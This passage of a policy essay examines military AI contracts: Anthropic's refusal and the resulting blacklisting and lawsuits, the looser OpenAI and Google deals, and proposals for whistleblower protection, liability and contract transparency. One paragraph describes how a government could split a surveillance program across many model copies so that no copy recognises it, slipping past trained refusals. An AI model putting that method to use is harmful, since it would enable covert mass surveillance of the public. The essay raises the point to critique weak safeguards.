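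On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

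### What OpenAI's terms restrict

Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal that he said included the same two limits. OpenAI's published wording is looser. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. It also forbids the independent direction of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

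Understanding AI concluded that neither clause meaningfully restricts the government. Nearly all the surveillance authorities on the list predate the Snowden revelations and had not prevented the collection of phone records. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercially available data at scale. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, and had written that it did not think it needed one. No US law bans fully autonomous weapons. The weapons clause depends on the Pentagon's own policy, so unless another term fixes that policy at the date of signing, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by itself, much as a company can revise its own published principles.

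In addition to the contract's wording, OpenAI said that it would train its models to refuse forbidden requests, restrict how the Pentagon could deploy them and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. These measures could catch some misuse. However, the government could divide a surveillance program among many copies of a model so that no copy received enough information to identify it. An engineer who recognized the program would have to expose it even though it was classified, and could be prosecuted for doing so.

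The Intercept also found two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. That description is broader than the clauses OpenAI published. The redacted oversight section may support it, but people outside the deal cannot check.

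### Google's classified agreement and two resignations

Google signed its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. By 1 May, the Pentagon had said that several of the largest technology companies had accepted "any lawful use" on its classified networks, according to a New York Times report that Currier (2026) reposted.

Turner had tried to prevent this. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but senior staff never replied. Turner also appealed to Jeff Dean, who in 2018 had defended Dragonfly to Poulson and, like Hassabis, signed a personal pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean had since spoken out against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses that he never did.

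Google's deal reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June.

René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, resigned the same month. He had joined Google in 2017, and he said the AI Principles were among the things that made the company attractive. His objection went further than Turner's, because he is a pacifist who will not work for militaries that fight offensive wars. Anthropic's two limits would probably not have satisfied him. But both men complained of secrecy. Mayrhofer wrote that Google no longer debated or communicated such decisions internally and that they were "just decided by top-level management", according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026).

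Turner and Mayrhofer are witnesses with a grievance, and Google's contract is not public. Still, Turner had to remind his managers of a personal pledge, whereas in 2018 Poulson could quote a company rule against his. Staff protest had ended Google's role in Maven, but eight years later, by Turner's account, it did not produce a single binding provision.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. The first lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had offered no evidence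 that the company planned sabotage. A day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

Anthropic lost the second case. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct matters. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

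On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court said that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors, so her ruling protects a company that argues for limits but does not help it get them into a contract. If the September ruling stands, insisting on such limits becomes riskier, because a company that can enforce them against the Pentagon may face exclusion. Without enforceable terms, a company has to rely on the Pentagon's word.

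### Whether Anthropic's limits held

Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence against Poulson's view that voluntary limits do not hold a company back. Anthropic wanted military work and had a contract worth up to $200 million, but it kept its two limits. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected the blacklisting to cost it tens of billions of dollars over the coming years. Poulson dismissed Google's withdrawal from JEDI as a cheap gesture, but that criticism does not fit a refusal that put so much money at risk.

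But the limits that remained were narrow. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even after Hegseth's ban. Anthropic's terms forbade lethal autonomous warfare but left room for a model to propose targets for a person to approve. Google's 2018 weapons clause similarly left most military work open.

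Anthropic also had no way to check whether the Pentagon was respecting its terms. Judge Lin described them as purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. When a reporter asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic refused to sign away its limits, but the public has almost no evidence of whether the military observed them while they were in force.

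The Pentagon, meanwhile, found other suppliers. By September, Michael was saying that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In October, though, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. A refusal can therefore slow the customer down, especially when the product is better than its rivals. But OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to supply the same networks, much as other contractors had taken over Maven after Google left.

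A company can keep to a voluntary limit even when doing so causes it serious harm, but the limit does not bind a customer who can buy a similar product without it. Poulson is wrong if he means that no company will ever keep its word when military money is at stake, but he is right that the public can't rely on one company's word to restrain the military. Amodei seems to agree. He told CBS the day after the ban that in the long run limiting domestic mass surveillance "is Congress's job".

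## Poulson's case for outside oversight and transparency

Poulson asked Congress to step in long before Amodei did. In his 2018 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, he called Dragonfly "part of a broad pattern of unaccountable decision-making across the tech industry". He has since proposed protection for employees who speak out or refuse work, legal liability for companies, and much closer public monitoring of government contracts.

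### Oversight and whistleblowers

Poulson timed his letter for a hearing at which Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, was about to testify. The Intercept reported that Google had refused for almost two months to answer questions about Dragonfly in public. Poulson urged the senators to make Enright respond to the concerns of the 14 human rights groups. Executives can't ignore a senator's questions at a hearing as easily as a company can ignore an open letter. This kind of oversight addresses the first weakness Poulson had found, that Google could decline to explain how it interpreted its own principles.

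But senators have to know what to ask about. Congress learned of Dragonfly from the press, which had learned of it from Google's staff. Poulson warned that Google's leaders would clamp down on the sort of internal investigation that had exposed the project, and he asked the committee to protect future whistleblowers.

He expanded on this request in his 2019 op-ed for The New York Times, asking lawmakers in North America to guarantee explicit protections like those the European Union had recently passed, and civil society groups to set up a legal defense fund. He wrote that someone at his exit interview had told him Google could forgive his politics unless he did something "unforgivable, like speaking to the press".

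Poulson had felt this kind of pressure himself. In a later interview with Lucas Maaser of the International Peace Bureau, he said he kept quiet during the Maven protests partly because he had just taken a stand in academia over the use of public money. He said resigning in protest is harder the second time.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would meet part of Poulson's request. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) explains that the bill would protect workers who report a security hole or safety failure in an AI system to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Workers whose company retaliated could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward. The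 bill was still in committee in June 2026.

The whistleblower protections that Legisletter describes might not have helped the people who exposed Maven and Dragonfly. They went to journalists, whom Legisletter does not list among the protected recipients. An employee who objects to a lawful military product that works as intended may also have no safety failure to report.

### Objectors, organizing and informed consent

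Poulson also asked for legal protection for conscientious objectors, who refuse to work on a project whether or not they leak information about it. One objector rarely changes a company's plans, because managers can give the work to somebody else. Poulson acknowledged that a single engineer's complaints won't make a company act against its financial interests. He therefore wanted the law to protect organizing as well, and accused technology companies of quietly fighting such protections.

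Poulson's largest example of collective action was the walkout of 20,000 Google workers on 1 November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google and other technology companies then made concessions on forced arbitration, which keeps employees' complaints out of court. The walkout shows that employees can change how a company treats them, but Maven is better evidence that they can also change its products.

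Neither protection helps people much if they don't know what their work may be used for, as Poulson didn't before the Dragonfly leak. The Bend Bulletin's *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018) described employees across the industry who wanted to know how their companies were using the technology they built. In effect, they were asking for informed consent, which would require a company to tell its staff the purpose of their work in time for them to refuse it.

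Such a rule would be hard to apply in full. An engineer who improves translation software can't approve every later use of it, and a company can't describe a classified contract to staff who lack clearance. A narrower duty to disclose the uses a company already has in mind would still have required Google to tell Poulson about Dragonfly.

Poulson wants outsiders to hold companies to account, but he gives workers this central role because staff could see what the public could not, including Dragonfly's source code. In the op-ed, he wrote that Google's own privacy team had set Dragonfly back more than bad press, Vice President Mike Pence's calls to end the project, or two rounds of questioning in Congress. This somewhat understates the outside pressure, since that team acted only after The Intercept had exposed the project using information from employees.

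Poulson told Maaser that he wants coalitions that include independent civil society groups, because unions often represent the interests of workers, which can differ dramatically from the public's. He also complained about senior colleagues who used the idea of changing a company from the inside as an excuse to do nothing.

### Legal liability and the Cisco case

Poulson wrote in the op-ed that public shaming has a mixed record. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao. A House committee chairman later told Yahoo's Jerry Yang that the company's leaders were moral "pygmies", but Shi remained in prison. Thermo Fisher, however, said it would stop selling equipment in Xinjiang after The New York Times reported that the company's DNA analyzers were aiding the surveillance of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group.

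Poulson used a lawsuit against Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, to argue for legal consequences. Members of Falun Gong, a religious group that the Chinese government persecutes, accused Cisco of building a surveillance system tailored to help Beijing suppress them. According to Poulson, Cisco boasted in its marketing materials that its video analyzer could recognize more than 90 percent of Falun Gong "pictorial information". In such a suit, a judge can order a company to produce internal records and, if it loses, to compensate its victims, even if it rewrites its principles or declines to comment.

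The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over certain claims by foreigners under international law. A district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived it, holding that the plaintiffs could sue Cisco for aiding and abetting violations.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that the statute lets courts hear cases but does not itself give anyone a claim. In 2004 the court had left judges some room to create new claims under it. The majority ended that, reasoning that such claims always risk complicating foreign policy and that the power to create them belongs to Congress. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture. The court held that this law covers people who subject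 someone to torture but not those who aid and abet it.

The Supreme Court's judgment in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) then sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. Little of the case seems likely to survive. No court has held a trial on whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege, and CFR's *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the ruling prevents courts from effectively examining those claims under federal law.

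In 2019 Poulson wrote that the failure to punish Cisco had "set a precedent" for American companies to build AI for political repression abroad. He was using the term loosely, because the case was still pending. There is now a legal precedent, but it concerns who may create a legal claim and is not a ruling that Cisco's alleged conduct was acceptable.

The Cisco ruling makes Poulson's last request in the op-ed more important. He asked legislators to support a legally binding instrument requiring businesses to uphold human rights under international law. Such an agreement would not leave a company to apply international standards to itself, as Google's human rights clause had. After the ruling, victims would probably also need Congress to give them a right to sue to enforce the agreement in American courts.

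Liability also has limits. The Cisco litigation has lasted about fifteen years, and courts usually get involved only after someone has been harmed. A similar claim would have done little about Maven or JEDI, where Google's critics objected to the work itself and had no identified victim who could sue.

### Contract data and information requests

Poulson later put more of his effort into research that doesn't depend on new laws or leaks. In *Yes you too can return the corporate gaze*, Poulson (2021) argued that tech workers had become good at refusing work but had neglected to monitor the companies they were organizing against. He wrote that whistleblowing has "enormous costs" and that organized research could reduce how much information whistleblowers have to gather, even if it used only sources that don't violate nondisclosure agreements.

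Poulson told Maaser that he searches new contract notices almost daily for terms such as "facial recognition", looks up unfamiliar companies, and traces their owners and subsidiaries. When a record looks interesting, he files a freedom of information request for the contract.

This can reveal unannounced deals. A 2021 profile republished by ACRE, an advocacy group, describes a company called SmileML, whose iPhone game had people copy emoji expressions to produce data for training an AI to read faces. SmileML sold the technology for $235,000 to US Special Operations Command, which used it in intelligence and surveillance projects. The company was a subcontractor to the British arms maker BAE Systems, so a search of direct contracts would have missed the sale.

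Poulson wrote that "essentially any motivated data scientist" could have done his research, but that still excludes most of the public. For his 2020 report, he wrote more than 9,000 rules to reconcile variant company names and recorded more than 5,000 links between companies and their owners. Pentagon contracts enter the government's contract database 90 days late, and officials often correct errors years after signing. A few contracts are listed with a potential value of almost exactly one trillion dollars. IBM, itself a large government contractor, was running the database.

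Information requests can provide the detail that the database lacks, but agencies may refuse them. In 2018 The Intercept asked for records about Google's technology in Project Maven. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information", a category that the law defines largely through physical hazards such as explosives and pipelines. The memo explaining the decision is dated nine months after the request. Poulson's own request for contracts with Pivotal Software, a Dell subsidiary, took nearly a year. The Intercept obtained the 2025 AI contracts by suing, but few requesters can afford to sue.

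In *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) call this secrecy a "triple black box". How an AI system reaches its results is often unclear, national security rules hide how the military uses it, and commercial secrecy hides what the vendor has built. Between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon also removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance from the public databases.

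The Pentagon has also turned to Other Transaction agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary contracts and avoid many of the usual oversight rules. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and the July 2025 AI deals also took this form. About half of the agreements go to groups of companies, which do not always disclose all their members or how they divide the money. Poulson's method is therefore likely to miss a growing share of military AI work.

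Even complete contract records may not show what a product does. Poulson sat in on Amazon webinars that marketed facial and emotion recognition to intelligence agencies, but the resulting contract might list only cloud computing. Contract data would not have exposed Dragonfly, because the US government was not buying it.

Disclosure also does not stop a contract by itself. Poulson's research can start an inquiry, but someone with legal power has to complete it. After Tech Inquiry obtained the border agency's plans for Google Cloud, Google denied that it was helping with border enforcement, and the matter largely ended there. Poulson asked Maaser what options remained in such a case, apart from employees leaking internal messages.

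### The democratic objection

In July 2019 Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, called coverage of Maven "overblown" and said that the place to express concern about weapons was "at the ballot box". Brad Smith of Microsoft similarly said that his company's employees "expect a voice, but not to decide". Voters elect the government that sets military policy, but not the engineers at a technology company.

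Poulson replied in the notes to his 2020 report that neither man seemed to want a participatory democracy, "except, perhaps, through corporate lobbying". He made the same complaint about Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, who had urged software developers to confine their moral influence to voting. Palantir was spending millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

This reply exposes a double standard, since a company that lobbies the government for contracts between elections can't reasonably tell its staff to wait for the next election. But it does not show that employees should decide military policy, and giving influence to another unelected group would not offset the influence of lobbyists.

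A better answer for Poulson is that employees who refuse to build a weapon do not veto government policy, because the military can go to another supplier, as it did with Maven. He rejected the idea that civilian institutions have a duty to serve the military just because they employ leading researchers. He could add that voters can't judge a program if the government withholds every page about it.

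The objection is weakest against his legal proposals. Elected legislators would have to pass any law on whistleblowers or corporate liability. A right of conscientious objection would let an employee refuse to take part in the work, but the company would still decide whether to do it. Poulson told the profile's author that employees should "have a voice in whether that work is performed", which is close to what Smith was willing to grant.

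The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the same issue, but employees were not a party to it. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, summarizes Daniel Castro's view that the argument is about whether the executive branch, private vendors or Congress should set the limits on military AI. Brown's appeal to the ballot box supports having elected officials rather than companies set those limits, but it does not show that the Pentagon should set them alone.

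### Duties on the government as buyer

Poulson would mostly give rights and information to people outside the government, whereas Toh and Ayoub would place duties on the government as a buyer and user of AI.

| Problem | Poulson's proposals | Brennan Center's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The public can't see how the military uses AI | Whistleblower protection, contract research and information requests | Unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with links to contract records |
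| Employees must help with work they oppose | Protection for objectors and organizing | None |
| A product contributes to abuse | Liability under human rights law | Binding safeguards, and a ban on autonomous weapons that leave too little room for human judgment |
| The military buys unreliable systems | None specifically | More independent testing, and contract rights to audit commercial software |
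| The government buys private data about Americans | None specifically | A ban on buying data that the law or the Constitution protects |

The Brennan Center's approach can cover classified systems that Poulson's contract research can't. It also addresses the danger that the technology may not work, which he has said less about. Toh and Ayoub cite a Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. A military tester could catch that problem without a leak, but nobody at the Pentagon would have been responsible for overseeing Dragonfly or Cisco's sales to China.

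Relying on the buyer has a weakness similar to the one Poulson found at Google. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, are not legally binding. The Defense Innovation Unit turned them into guidelines and asked vendors to fill in worksheets to show that they complied. When it reviewed the results in 2022, it found that contractors often left out basic details about their algorithms and that the department depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025. Toh and Ayoub therefore want Congress to write safeguards into law and hire independent experts to help check them. They also want tighter rules on lobbying and campaign money, which would address Poulson's complaint about corporate influence.

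Congress has so far done more to regulate the Pentagon as a buyer of AI than to create the rights Poulson wants. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defense committees when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons. LawAI, a research institute, reports that the defense act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying more.

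Congress has not enacted two of Poulson's proposals, the federal whistleblower bill and a general right for employees to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The defense fund needs donors more than legislation, and Poulson told Maaser that Tech Inquiry lacked the resources to offer whistleblowers serious support. The contract database and the Freedom of Information Act already existed when he began using them. As for the international instrument, campaigners were still asking for binding rules on military AI and corporate accountability in Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), published six days after the Cisco ruling.
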